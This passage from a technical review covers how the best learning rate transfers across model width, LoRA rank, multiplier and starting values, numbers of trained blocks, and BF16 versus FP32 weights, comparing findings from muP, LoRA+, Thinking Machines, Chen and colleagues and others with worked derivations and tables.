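The main cause they identify is batch size. In a batch of $B$ tokens, the change in one token's output includes a contribution from that token's own gradient, which grows as $n$, and contributions from the other $B-1$ tokens, which each grow only as $\sqrt n$. In the simplest model, the signs of these other contributions are random, so their sum grows as $\sqrt{Bn}$ and dominates when $B$ is much larger than $n$. The pretraining batches had 1,048,576 tokens, while the layers had at most 6,144 inputs.

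Weight decay made learning rates transfer for the rest of training. In the common version of AdamW, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, and once the weights have settled, the relative size of an update is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If a model is $m$ times wider, muP divides its learning rate by $m$. With $\lambda$ unchanged, the relative updates stay $\sqrt m$ times smaller than in the narrower model to the end of training, and in the experiments the learning rate then transferred poorly. It transferred well with independent weight decay, which raises $\lambda$ by a factor of $m$ so that $\eta\lambda$ is unchanged and the relative updates end up equal across widths.

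On this account, muP's lower learning rate for wide models acts mostly as an extra warm-up. In one comparison at 16 times the base width, relative updates began 16 times smaller with muP than without it, then caught up. Kosson and colleagues largely reproduced the benefit by adding an exponential warm-up to an unscaled learning rate, although muP remained slightly more stable at high rates. A longer linear warm-up didn't work as well.

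Kalra and Barkeshli give weight decay a smaller role. In their runs, the most stable set-ups transferred well without weight decay, and adding it did not fix the unstable ones. These results are closer to those of Kosson and colleagues than they appear, because Kosson and colleagues also found that, without weight decay, relative updates become similar across widths as the weights keep growing.

Neither group fine-tuned its language models, but the mechanism has consequences for fine-tuning. Weight decay takes about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to act. In one of the pretraining runs, with $\eta = 0.004$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 2,500 steps. At a fine-tuning rate of $10^{-5}$ and the same $\lambda$, it is a million steps. A typical fine-tuning run ends long before weight decay could even out any differences, so raising $\lambda$ won't fix a learning rate suited to a different width.

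Batch size has the opposite effect. A batch of eight examples with 500 tokens each has 4,000 tokens, about the same as the width of a 7-billion-weight model. A token's own contribution then matters about as much as the interference from the others, so the dependence on width should be closer to $1/n$ than in pretraining. With the million-token batches that Ai2 used for Olmo Hybrid, interference would dominate again. But this argument treats the tokens as unrelated, and fine-tuning examples for a single task often resemble each other, which would raise the alignment. The trained weights of a checkpoint may also line up with their inputs better than random weights do, which would lower the ratio. The net effect in a given fine-tuning run has to be measured.

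### The parts of muP that matter

Several groups have tested which of muP's rules produce transfer. Lingle (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploration of μ-Transfer*, trained transformers of widths 128, 512 and 2,048 at five learning rates, each four times the previous one. With plain muP, the same base rate was best at all three widths, but seemingly minor changes to the design moved the optimum. For example, many transformers have trainable "gains" that rescale each entry of a vector after normalisation. When the models included gains, the best rate at width 128 was 16 times the best rate at width 2,048, and using the narrow model's best rate on the wide model raised its loss by 0.052 nats.

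Lingle counted the runs with Lion, an optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount, as another failure because the best learning rate rose fourfold from width 128 to 2,048. But keeping the narrow model's rate gave a loss only 0.008 nats above the best, which is within O'Neill and colleagues' 0.01-nat basin.

Everett and colleagues tested four parametrizations on models of up to 26.8 billion weights and found that hyperparameters could transfer under all four if each type of layer had its own rule for the learning rate. Their best combination for Adam, which differed from muP, used the standard starting values, a constant learning rate for the embeddings and a rate proportional to $1/n$ everywhere else.

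Kalra and Barkeshli compared muP with a standard set-up in which every layer's rate falls as $1/n$. The two differ in the embedding rate, the normalisation layers' rate, the starting values of the output matrix and the attention constant, so they tested all 16 combinations at widths from 128 to 2,048. The standard set-up produced noisy loss curves because training was often unstable near the best learning rate, and a smooth formula fitted its losses about three times worse than muP's. Keeping the embedding rate constant across widths, with no other change, made the standard set-up match muP. Lowering the embedding rate in muP brought the instability back.

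It's odd that learning too slowly in one layer should destabilise a whole model, and Kalra and Barkeshli don't fully explain it. When they slowed the embeddings' learning partway through a muP run, switching earlier did more damage, and loss gaps of about 0.1 to 0.2 nats remained at the end. The embeddings' learning speed seems to matter most while they are still forming their basic structure.

A checkpoint already has that structure, so its embeddings are much less likely to hold back fine-tuning. The result still shows a weakness in lowering one global rate for larger models, because a lower rate also slows layers whose outputs don't grow more sensitive with width. It is unknown whether this measurably hurts fine-tuning. The experiments covered pretraining on one dataset, with one random seed per setting and models of up to about a billion weights.

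### A fitted rule against a transferred one

Developers can also skip the theory, measure the best rate at several small sizes and extrapolate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared this with muP on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward parts for each token. From models of 0.55 to 3 billion weights they fitted

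$$\eta^* = 38.46\;N^{-0.22}\,D^{-0.35},$$

where $N$ is the model's size and $D$ the number of training tokens. By this formula, ten times the weights lowers the best rate by a factor of 1.7 and ten times the data lowers it by 2.2.

They then pretrained models of 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted rate for all layers and once with settings transferred by muP. The fitted rate gave better results at both sizes. After a final stage of training with a falling learning rate, the 4-billion-weight model trained with the fitted rate scored 43.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 42.8% on a Chinese counterpart. The one trained with the muP settings scored 42.2% and 40.6%.

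The fitted exponent is consistent with the width effect. The small models kept the same ratio of width to depth. If their number of weights $N$ therefore grows roughly as the cube of the width $n$, $N^{-0.22}$ is about $n^{-0.67}$. That lies between the random case, $n^{-0.5}$, and the aligned case, $n^{-1}$, although greater depth may account for some of the fall.

The models used QK-Norm, a feature of newer models that normalises the two vectors whose product gives each attention score. This may explain why muP's separate learning rates for different layers brought no advantage here. Attention scores did not blow up as the standard models grew wider, but Zhou and colleagues reproduced the growth that had motivated muP when they left QK-Norm out. Giving the embeddings and other parts their own tuned rates also changed the loss very little, which appears to conflict with Kalra and Barkeshli's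 result. The two studies used models of different design and size, and nobody has yet run both tests on the same model.

The scores don't isolate the effect of muP's width rule. The muP settings came from a search on a single 2-billion-weight proxy, and the transfer combined the width rule with others for weight decay and longer training. A flaw in the search or in any of these rules would count against muP as a whole. All the runs were pretraining runs, so the formula's constants can't be used to predict fine-tuning rates. But if the best fine-tuning rate also falls as the amount of data grows, as the formula's data exponent implies for pretraining, then tuning on a fraction of the dataset to save compute will favour a rate that is too high for the full run.

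### When a small model's optimum is a good guide

Even a correct scaling rule guarantees only that the best base learning rate approaches a fixed value as the width goes to infinity. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves this for linear networks, which have no activation functions and are far simpler than transformers. At any finite width $n$, the best rate still differs somewhat from that limit, and *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) derives a difference proportional to $1/n$ under μP. By that estimate, the best rate for a 256-wide proxy is 16 times further from the limit than the best rate for a 4,096-wide model.

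In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) asked when this error shrinks quickly enough to make searching on small models worthwhile. The loss curve is roughly a parabola near its minimum, so a setting that is off by $b$ raises the loss roughly in proportion to $b^2$. Suppose the best setting at width $n$ differs from its limit by about $n^{-\beta}$, and the best achievable loss exceeds its own limit by about $n^{-\alpha}$. Copying the setting to a very wide model then adds about $n^{-2\beta}$ to the loss. They proved that, for large computing budgets, tuning a small model and copying its setting works better than tuning the target model directly exactly when $\beta > \alpha/2$.

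This condition can fail even under muP. One example is a two-layer network trained to tell whether a point lies inside a ball, a task that takes a very wide network to learn well. The best learning rate kept rising with width, and $\beta$ was only about $\alpha/2$, so copying the rate from a smaller network had no advantage. Copying worked much better for a four-block Llama-style model trained with Adam. Its loss improved at a rate of about $n^{-0.52}$, while the learning rate tuned at width 128 was still essentially optimal at 2,048. With Muon, the optimum moved more, and copying the rate from width 128 made the wide models perform somewhat worse.

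To explain the difference, Ghosh and colleagues separated the fall in loss due to a few dominant directions of weight change in each matrix from the remainder. With Adam, the leading 60 directions accounted for most of the fall, contributed almost the same amount at every width, and largely determined the best learning rate. Extra width mainly improved the remainder, which depended little on the learning rate. In a separate test with small image classifiers, the dominant part corresponded to easy examples and the remainder to hard ones.

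This suggests that a small model is a better guide to the learning rate when it already learns most of what can be learned from the fine-tuning data than when only the large model can do the task. This is a conjecture, because the theorem compares models that share one training procedure and differ only in width. The released checkpoints in a model family come in only a few sizes, and each has its own depth and training history, so no $\beta$ measured in pretraining applies to them.

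## How adapter rank, multiplier and starting values shift the best learning rate

LoRA's two trained matrices, $A$ and $B$, start from known values, so theorists can derive width rules for them even on a released checkpoint. But LoRA also adds the rank, the multiplier $s$ and the starting values as settings. Because the adapter's contribution is the product $sBA$, these settings and the learning rate together determine how far a layer's output moves. Changing any of the three can make a well-tuned learning rate too high or too low.

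Developers often change the adapter along with the model. Suppose someone tunes a small model at rank 16 with $\alpha = 32$, so that $s = \alpha/r = 2$, and then trains a larger model at rank 256. If they keep $\alpha$ at 32, $s$ falls to 0.125, but if they keep $\alpha$ at twice the rank, another common convention, $s$ stays at 2. Both choices give the larger model an adapter with the same number of weights, but in theory the best learning rates differ by a factor of four.

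### How one step changes the output

Chen and colleagues analyse a single adapted layer of width $n$ and freeze everything else, so the layer's input $x$ stays the same throughout training. They use one training example and move each weight by exactly $\eta$ per step. The adapter adds $z = sBAx$ to the layer's output. If a step changes $A$ by $\Delta A$ and $B$ by $\Delta B$, the added output changes by

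$$\Delta z = \underbrace{sB\,\Delta A\,x}_{\text{only } A \text{ moves}} + \underbrace{s\,\Delta B\,A x}_{\text{only } B \text{ moves}} + \underbrace{s\,\Delta B\,\Delta A\,x}_{\text{both move}}.$$

The change in $A$ lines up with the input, so each of the $r$ entries of $Ax$ moves by about $\eta n$, just as an output does in full fine-tuning. $B$ then combines these $r$ changes. Chen and colleagues model the entries of $B$ as random, so the changes partly cancel and contribute a factor of $\sqrt r$ instead of $r$. If a typical entry of $B$ has size $b$, the "only $A$ moves" term is about $s\eta n\sqrt r\,b$.

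The change in $B$ lines up with the vector $Ax$, so all $r$ contributions add up. If a typical entry of $Ax$ has size $a$, the "only $B$ moves" term is about $s\eta r a$. The "both move" term is about $s\eta^2 n\sqrt r$, assuming the signs of the two changes are unrelated. The sizes $a$ and $b$ depend on the starting values.

### The rules for width and rank

The usual start gives $A$ random entries with variance $1/n$ and sets $B$ to zero. The entries of $Ax$ are then about one at first, and grow to about $\eta n$ once $A$ has moved, if that is larger. After a few steps the entries of $B$ are about $\eta$. With these values the "only $B$ moves" term is the largest, and the first theorem follows:

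$$|\Delta z| \approx \max(s\eta r,\; s\eta^2 r n).$$

The expression $s\eta r$ describes the first step, when $A$ still has its starting values. The expression with $\eta^2$ is larger when $\eta n$ exceeds one, which at width $n = 4{,}096$ means a learning rate above roughly 0.00024.

Chen and colleagues require $\Delta z$ to keep about the same size as $n$ and $r$ grow, so that training neither blows up nor stalls. For multipliers between $1/r$ and 1, the expression with $\eta^2$ sets the stricter limit, so $\eta$ should be proportional to $1/\sqrt{srn}$. With $s = 1$ the best learning rate falls as $n^{-1/2}r^{-1/2}$. With $s = 1/r$ it falls as $n^{-1/2}$, whatever the rank. In the usual convention $sr$ equals $\alpha$, so the rule can also be written as

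$$\eta \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha n}},$$

and rank matters only if $\alpha$ changes with it.

The opposite start gives $B$ random entries with variance $1/r$ and sets $A$ to zero. The entries of $Ax$ are then about $\eta n$ after the first step, those of $B$ are about $1/\sqrt r$, and the second theorem is

$$|\Delta z| \approx \max(s\eta n,\; s\eta^2 n r).$$

With $s = 1$, $s\eta n$ sets the limit, so the best learning rate falls with width as $1/n$, as it does in full fine-tuning, and doesn't depend on rank.

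The table applies these rules to a move from width 2,048 and rank 16 to width 8,192 and rank 256. Each entry is the number to divide the learning rate by. A variant called rank-stabilised LoRA uses the multiplier $1/\sqrt r$.

| Set-up | For 4 times the width | For 16 times the rank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random $A$, $s = 1$ | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Random $A$, $s = 1/\sqrt r$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random $A$, $s = 1/r$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
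| Random $B$, $s = 1$ | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 4 | – | 4 |

A developer who keeps $s$ constant and corrects only for width would set the learning rate four times too high. The rules give only ratios because the theory doesn't determine the constants. With random $B$ and $s = 1/r$, the best rate can even rise. It grows in proportion to the rank until the rank reaches about $\sqrt n$, then stays at about $n^{-1/2}$. With all the constants set to one, the move in the table would make the best rate 1.4 times higher.

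The starting values also affect which matrix most of the learning happens in. When $A$ starts random and the learning rate follows the rule, the two terms in which $A$ moves shrink as $1/\sqrt r$ relative to the term in which only $B$ moves, so at high rank $A$ acts much like a fixed random projection and the learning happens in $B$. When $B$ starts random and $s = 1$, most of the learning happens in $A$ as long as the rank is far below the width.

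Stability also differs between the set-ups. With random $A$ and $s = 1/r$, the entries of $Ax$ grow as $\sqrt n$, and a higher rank doesn't reduce them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why training in that set-up diverges at learning rates only slightly above the best one. With random $B$ and $s = 1$, the entries stay at about one.

### Sweeps over rank

Chen and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning sweeps on a Llama model with one billion weights, a Qwen2.5 model with three billion, and a Qwen3 vision-language model with two billion. They also ran sweeps on two older models trained as classifiers, RoBERTa-large for text and ViT-Huge for images. Each learning rate was double the one below it. The ranks ran from 4 to 1,024 when $A$ started with random values and from 16 to 256 when $B$ did.

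With random $A$ and $s = 1$, the best learning rate fell as the rank rose, and on most models it roughly halved for each fourfold increase in rank, as the rule predicts. On the Qwen2.5 model, ranks 16 and 64 had the same best rate, probably because the loss curve was flat there and the grid was coarse. The best rate also fell with rank on the Llama model when the researchers held $s$ at 2 or 4. With this set-up, doubling the rate beyond the optimum could make the loss much worse or cause divergence.

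With random $A$ and $s = 1/r$, the best learning rates for different ranks were mostly within a factor of two of each other, although the ranks spanned a factor of 256. The best rate tended to be slightly lower at rank 4 than at higher ranks. In Thinking Machines' sweeps, which held $\alpha$ at 32, the best rate also changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, and it was lower at rank 1.

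With random $B$ and $s = 1$, the best rates were again close together across ranks, and on most models they matched the best rate for full fine-tuning. On RoBERTa-large, full fine-tuning worked best at a slightly lower rate than LoRA. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the classification head, a new output layer that they trained alongside the rest at a fixed rate of 0.001. That can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-Huge had the same kind of head trained at the same rate, and its best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning matched.

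A developer can use this match to tune full fine-tuning with less memory, by running the sweep with a random-$B$ adapter and reusing the best learning rate. Chen and colleagues measured GPU memory on an 8-billion-weight Llama, where full fine-tuning needed more than twice as much as LoRA at rank 256. The match also held for an image generator and in their reinforcement-learning runs, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. Because both best rates follow the $1/n$ rule, they should change with width in the same way, but they need not start out equal. The evidence that they do comes from sweeps with a single random seed.

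Each sweep varied the rank within a single model, so the sweeps also tested the rules for rank much better than the rules for width. Someone who tunes LoRA on a small model and then fully fine-tunes a much wider one would also be relying on the untested $1/n$ rule.

Other groups' data on width are hard to reconcile with the theory. If the best learning rate falls as $n^{-1/2}$ for LoRA in the usual set-up and as $1/n$ for full fine-tuning, the ratio between them should grow as $\sqrt n$. Thinking Machines fitted the best rates of 14 models and found no such growth. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA's best rate stayed flat, but this is weaker evidence against the $n^{-1/2}$ rule because their Qwen3 models differ only fivefold in width. Over that range, the rule predicts that the best rate falls by a factor of 2.2, which is less than the gap between neighbouring rates in their sweep.

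With the usual random-$A$ start, the factor for converting a LoRA learning rate to one for full fine-tuning is about 10 according to Thinking Machines and about 33 according to O'Neill and colleagues. Theory doesn't yet explain either number. Thinking Machines tried to derive the factor by treating full-rank LoRA as equivalent to full fine-tuning, and got the width divided by $2\alpha$. By that formula, the factor would be 64 at width 4,096 and $\alpha = 32$, and would double when the width doubled, but in their sweeps it stayed near 10.

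### Earlier attempts to fix the scaling

Hu and colleagues' original multiplier, $\alpha/r$, limits the size of the updates as the rank changes. In 2023 Damjan Kalajdzievski argued that this multiplier shrinks the updates too much at high rank, and proposed $\alpha/\sqrt r$ instead, which is the multiplier used in rank-stabilised LoRA.

How the multiplier $s$ should scale with rank $r$ depends on the optimiser. In plain gradient descent, the gradient of $B$ contains a factor of $s$, and the adapter multiplies the resulting change in $B$ by another $s$. With $r$ contributions, the effect of a first step is proportional to $s^2 r$, which stays constant if $s$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt r$. Adam removes the scale of the gradient, including its factor of $s$, so the effect is proportional to $sr$ and stays constant if $s$ is proportional to $1/r$. Under Adam, rank-stabilised LoRA therefore still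 needs a learning rate that falls slowly with rank, as $r^{-1/4}$ in Chen and colleagues' analysis.

In *LoRA+*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) studied what happens when the width $n$ grows and the rank stays fixed. They showed that if $A$ and $B$ share one learning rate, the output change from updating $A$ alone and the change from updating $B$ alone cannot both keep a useful size in a very wide model. Both can if the rate for $A$ falls as $1/n$ and the rate for $B$ stays constant. This determines how the rates should scale with width but not their values, so they recommended fixing the ratio of $B$'s rate to $A$'s at some number above one and then tuning a single rate as usual.

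The best ratio varied widely in their tests. For RoBERTa, it was about 16 when $B$ started with random values and 4 to 8 when $A$ did. For a 7-billion-weight Llama, it was about 2 to 4. After instruction tuning, that Llama model's MMLU accuracy was about 1.3% higher with separate rates than with the best shared rate. On an easier sentence-classification task, a shared rate was nearly optimal.

Chen and colleagues extended this work by letting the rank grow with the width. They also mention an empirical rule for carrying learning rates across LoRA ranks, from *Function-Space Learning Rates* by Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2025), which does not explain why the rates scale as they do.

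### Four settings that act as two

For LoRA with a randomly initialized $A$, Thinking Machines list four settings a developer might tune: $\alpha$, the spread $\sigma_A$ of $A$'s starting values, and the learning rates $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ of the two matrices. Under Adam, these settings affect training only through two combinations.

To see why, choose any positive numbers $p$ and $q$. Multiply $\sigma_A$ and $\eta_A$ by $p$, multiply $\eta_B$ by $q$, and divide $\alpha$ by $pq$. At every step $A$ is now $p$ times as large as before and $B$ is $q$ times as large, but the smaller $\alpha$ exactly offsets this in the product. The gradients change in scale, which Adam ignores, so the model goes through the same training run. (This is exact only if $\epsilon$ is zero and there is no weight decay, whose strength depends on the learning rate.)

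The two combinations that stay the same under this change are

$$\alpha\,\sigma_A\,\eta_B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sigma_A}{\eta_A}.$$

The product $\alpha\sigma_A\eta_B$ sets the size of the first updates. Only $B$'s learning rate appears because $B$ starts at zero, so early changes to $A$ have no effect on the output. The ratio $\sigma_A/\eta_A$ is roughly the number of steps $A$ takes to move well away from its starting values. In the widely used PEFT library, $A$'s starting values lie between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.009 at width 4,096. An entry of $A$ can move that far in about 9 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, but takes about 900 at $10^{-5}$.

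Thinking Machines also use the starting values to explain why rank hardly matters when $s = \alpha/r$. If $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and $a_i^\top$ the matching row of $A$, then

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \alpha\cdot\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top},$$

so the adapter is $\alpha$ times an average over $r$ pairs. Each pair starts from the same distribution at any rank, and the first step changes each by the same amount on average. Averaging over more pairs leaves the expected value unchanged, so the expected first update doesn't depend on the rank. In practice the early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the team suspected a bug was making the software ignore the rank. The curves for ranks 16 and 256 drifted apart as training went on, which the argument allows, since it covers only the first step.

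Starting $B$ at zero also makes a constant learning rate act like a rising one, because changes to $A$ affect the output more as $B$ grows. By the end of the full runs, $B$ could stretch a vector more than $A$ could. Short runs end before $B$ has grown as much, so they need a higher rate. Preliminary evidence suggests the rate should be about 1.5 times higher for runs under roughly 100 steps. This is another reason short trial runs tend to favour a rate too high for the full run.

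### Can the multiplier do what the learning rate cannot?

*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) claims that raising $\alpha$ brings gains that tuning the learning rate cannot match. It proposes LoRA-$\alpha$, which uses the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning and, for language models, sets $\alpha = 256\sqrt r$ by default. At rank 16, this gives $\alpha = 1{,}024$ and $s = 64$, whereas common practice sets $\alpha$ to 16 or 32.

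The main evidence comes from sweeps on Llama 3 models with one and eight billion weights. On the smaller model, two sweeps started from a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and $\alpha = 16$. One raised only the learning rate and the other raised only $\alpha$. Both gave U-shaped loss curves, but raising $\alpha$ led to a lower minimum. When both settings varied, a larger $\alpha$ went with a lower best learning rate and a lower best loss, especially at high rank.

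To explain this, the paper groups Chen and colleagues' terms differently. It uses "signal" for the two terms in which only one matrix changes and "drift" for the term in which both change. The drift can push the loss up. Under Adam, the signal is proportional to $s\eta$ and the drift to $s\eta^2$. A higher learning rate $\eta$ therefore increases the drift relative to the signal, while a larger multiplier $s$ leaves their ratio unchanged.

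Multiplying $\alpha$ by $m$ has exactly the same effect as multiplying only $B$'s learning rate by $m$ (this is the two-setting argument with $p = 1$ and $q = m$). Raising the shared learning rate speeds up both matrices, so these experiments compared speeding up $B$ alone with speeding up both.

Likewise, raising $\alpha$ tenfold and cutting both rates tenfold has the same effect as cutting only $A$'s rate tenfold. The first updates stay the same size, but $A$ takes ten times as long to move away from its starting values. In a run of about 3,100 steps on the billion-weight Llama, which has a width of 2,048, this takes about 640 steps at a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, compared with 64 at $2\times10^{-4}$.

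The claim holds when $A$ and $B$ share one learning rate, as they usually do. But a developer who sets the two rates separately, as in LoRA+, can get the same effect without changing $\alpha$. The paper acknowledges earlier findings that a larger $\alpha$ acts like a joint change in learning rate and starting values.

Only experiments can settle whether training $A$ more slowly helps. The table shows average scores on mathematics, coding and common-sense benchmarks for Llama 2 with seven billion weights. The tuned rows give the best result across values from 0.1 to 10 times the base value.

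| Method | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, $\alpha = r$, rate $2\times10^{-5}$ | 29.4 | 33.5 |
| LoRA-$\alpha$, default | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| LoRA, tuned learning rate | 40.2 | 42.7 |
| LoRA-$\alpha$, tuned $\alpha$ | 41.5 | 44.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.6 | 44.6 |

Most of the improvement over plain LoRA comes from correcting a learning rate that was far too low. Tuning the rate alone gained 10.8 of the 12.1 points at rank 16 and 9.2 of the 11.4 at rank 128, and it beat the default version of LoRA-$\alpha$ at both ranks. A slower $A$ could account for the remaining 1.3 and 2.2 points. Even these figures may overstate its benefit, because the sweep stopped at ten times the base rate, and O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA's best rate was more than ten times that of full fine-tuning.

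In a longer test on reasoning data, using a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with 7 billion weights, LoRA at ten times the base learning rate did as well as LoRA-$\alpha$ at rank 64 (39.6 against 39.4) but worse at rank 256 (40.9 against 42.8). Thinking Machines, however, could not improve on the standard starting values and $\alpha = 32$ in its experiments. If slowing $A$ does help at high rank, drift may not be the reason, because in Chen and colleagues' analysis the "both move" term shrinks relative to the largest term as the rank rises. It should therefore do less harm at high rank, where LoRA-$\alpha$ has the clearest advantage.

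The square-root rule for $\alpha$ has less support than the general finding that a low learning rate needs a large $\alpha$. The researchers fixed the exponent at one half and fitted only the coefficient, which was 256 for the smaller Llama on instruction data, 512 for the larger one, and 1,024 for both on reasoning data. In their theoretical argument, they match LoRA's average curvature at the start of training to that of full fine-tuning. This gives $\alpha = \sqrt r/\sigma_A$, or about $111\sqrt r$ at width 4,096, and implies that $\alpha$ should also grow with the square root of the width. But they connect curvature to the learning rate using the stability limit for plain gradient descent, and they trained with AdamW. Chen and colleagues' rules for sign-based steps imply that, at a fixed learning rate, the best $\alpha$ doesn't depend on rank.

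### Changing rank and alpha at a fixed learning rate

O'Neill and colleagues measured how much rank and $\alpha$ affect held-out loss when the learning rate is fixed. They trained the 4- and 8-billion-weight Qwen3 models on two datasets at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, changing either the rank or $\alpha$ from a standard set-up with rank 64 and $\alpha = 32$. The table gives the range of changes in loss across the four combinations of model and dataset.

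| Rank | $\alpha$ | $s$ | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 4 | +0.006 to +0.010 |
| 16 | 32 | 2 | +0.003 to +0.006 |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | +0.0009 to +0.0028 |
| 128 | 32 | 0.25 | −0.0008 to +0.0004 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.25 | +0.0022 to +0.0082 |
| 64 | 64 | 1 | +0.0009 to +0.0037 |

Doubling the rank to 128 and halving $\alpha$ to 16 each reduce $s$ from 0.5 to 0.25. Doubling the rank had almost no effect on the loss, while halving $\alpha$ raised it by up to 0.008 nats. This fits the rule $\eta\propto1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, in which the best learning rate doesn't depend on rank when $\alpha$ is fixed. But the doubled rank also gave the adapter more capacity, which may have hidden a small increase in loss from a mismatched learning rate.

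The higher loss at ranks 8 and 16 could come from too little capacity, a learning rate that no longer suits the adapter, or both. O'Neill and colleagues attribute it to capacity, but they did not sweep the learning rate at each rank, so their data can't rule out the learning rate as a cause. Either way, with $\alpha$ fixed, using one learning rate across a sixteenfold range of ranks raised the loss by no more than about 0.01 nats. They did not test raising $\alpha$ in step with the rank, the convention Chen and colleagues used when they saw the best learning rate change.

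## How the number of trained layers and numerical precision shift the best learning rate

Developers who move to a larger model may also save memory by training only some of its transformer blocks, or by storing the weights in a less precise number format. Chen and colleagues studied how these two choices affect the best learning rate, mainly for training that changes the pretrained weights directly. They trained only the last $k$ blocks, froze the rest, and searched for the best rate at each $k$. The best rate fell roughly as $1/k$ when updates accumulated in 32-bit weights, but only as $1/\sqrt k$ when the optimiser wrote them straight into 16-bit weights. Their search method, TipSweep, uses these rules to tune a large model by training only its last block.

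### How 16-bit weights lose small updates

The 32-bit format FP32 stores a number to about seven significant digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, covers the same range but keeps only two or three digits. Near a weight $w$, neighbouring BF16 values are between $|w|/256$ and $|w|/128$ apart, and the computer rounds each result to the nearest one. This rounding discards every update smaller than $|w|/512$ and some as large as $|w|/256$, as Singh (2026) explains in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*.

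*Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) reports a median weight size of about 0.025 in the blocks of a 1.5-billion-weight model. Near that size, BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update must exceed about 0.00006 to change a weight. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, AdamW's update is about 0.00001, so rounding returns the weight to its previous value at every step. A thousand such updates in the same direction should move the weight by 0.01, but they leave it unchanged.

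Standard mixed-precision training avoids this loss by keeping an FP32 master copy of the weights. The model computes in BF16, but AdamW adds its updates to the master copy, and after about seven steps the BF16 version of this weight changes to its next representable value. The extra precision takes more memory. In Chen and colleagues' fastest single-GPU set-up, full-depth training of a 6.7-billion-weight model needed 123 GiB with FP32 weights and 73 GiB with BF16 weights.

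Without a master copy, the learning rate also determines which weights can move. In a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) found that only about 1% of the weights could move at a rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. That share rose to 9–10% at $5\times10^{-6}$ and 54–64% at $5\times10^{-5}$. It rises with the rate because an update of size $\eta$ can only move weights smaller than about $256\eta$ to $512\eta$. If the weights form a bell curve around zero, doubling a small threshold roughly doubles the number of weights below it, because the curve is nearly flat at its centre. The growth slows once the threshold reaches the size of a typical weight.

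### Deriving the two rules

Let $g_l$ be the gradient for block $l$ and $u_l$ the direction of AdamW's step, so that the block's weights change by $-\eta u_l$. To a first approximation, this change lowers the loss by $\eta d_l$, where $d_l$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $g_l$ and $u_l$. For $k$ trained blocks, the total reduction is

$$-\Delta L \approx \eta\,D_k\,\phi(\eta), \qquad D_k = \sum_{l} d_l,$$

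where $\phi(\eta)$ is the share of the reduction that survives rounding.

Chen and colleagues assume that each trained block contributes a similar amount, which makes $D_k$ proportional to $k$. They also assume that, at the best learning rate, a step lowers the loss by about the same amount whatever the value of $k$. With FP32 weights, rounding loses almost nothing, so $\phi = 1$. With BF16 weights, $\phi$ is proportional to $\eta$, because the share of weights that move grows with $\eta$ and each one that moves contributes about as much as an average weight would have without rounding. Keeping the loss reduction constant then requires

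$$k\,\eta = \text{constant} \;\Rightarrow\; \eta \propto \frac1k \quad \text{(FP32)}, \qquad k\,\eta^2 = \text{constant} \;\Rightarrow\; \eta \propto \frac1{\sqrt k} \quad \text{(BF16)}.$$

Training 32 blocks instead of one at the same learning rate makes the total reduction 32 times larger. With FP32 weights, offsetting this requires dividing the rate by 32. With BF16 weights, dividing by $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$ is enough, because it makes each intended update 5.7 times smaller and also reduces the share of updates that survive rounding by a factor of 5.7, and $5.7\times5.7\approx32$. Applying the BF16 rule to an FP32 run would set the rate 5.7 times too high.

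The derivation depends mainly on the assumption of a constant loss reduction, which it doesn't explain. Under the first-order formula, a larger step always reduces the loss more, so the formula can't be used to predict where training becomes unstable. The evidence for the assumption is empirical and comes from the first 3,000 steps of 20 runs on billion-weight Llama models, covering SFT and DPO, both precisions and five values of $k$. At the tuned rates, the loss reductions per step were similar for every $k$, and the blocks contributed comparable amounts. The terms that the formula leaves out were small in most settings. In DPO with FP32 weights, they grew with $k$ but remained smaller than the first-order term.

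### The measured rates

To find the best learning rates, the researchers first tried values a factor of two apart, then tried two more, a factor of $\sqrt2$ above and below the best one. The table gives the rate with the lowest final training loss when they trained one block and when they trained all blocks. The Llama 3.2 models have one billion weights and 16 blocks, and DeepSeek-Coder has 6.7 billion weights and 32 blocks.

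| Task and model | Weights | Best rate, one block | Best rate, all blocks | Measured fall | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Llama 3.2 | FP32 | $6.1\times10^{-5}$ | $5.4\times10^{-6}$ | 11 | 16 |
| SFT, Llama 3.2 | BF16 | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ | $3.1\times10^{-5}$ | 4 | 4 |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 | FP32 | $2.7\times10^{-6}$ | $1.7\times10^{-7}$ | 16 | 16 |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 | BF16 | $2.2\times10^{-5}$ | $5.4\times10^{-6}$ | 4 | 4 |
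| SFT, DeepSeek-Coder | FP32 | $2.4\times10^{-4}$ | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | 16 | 32 |
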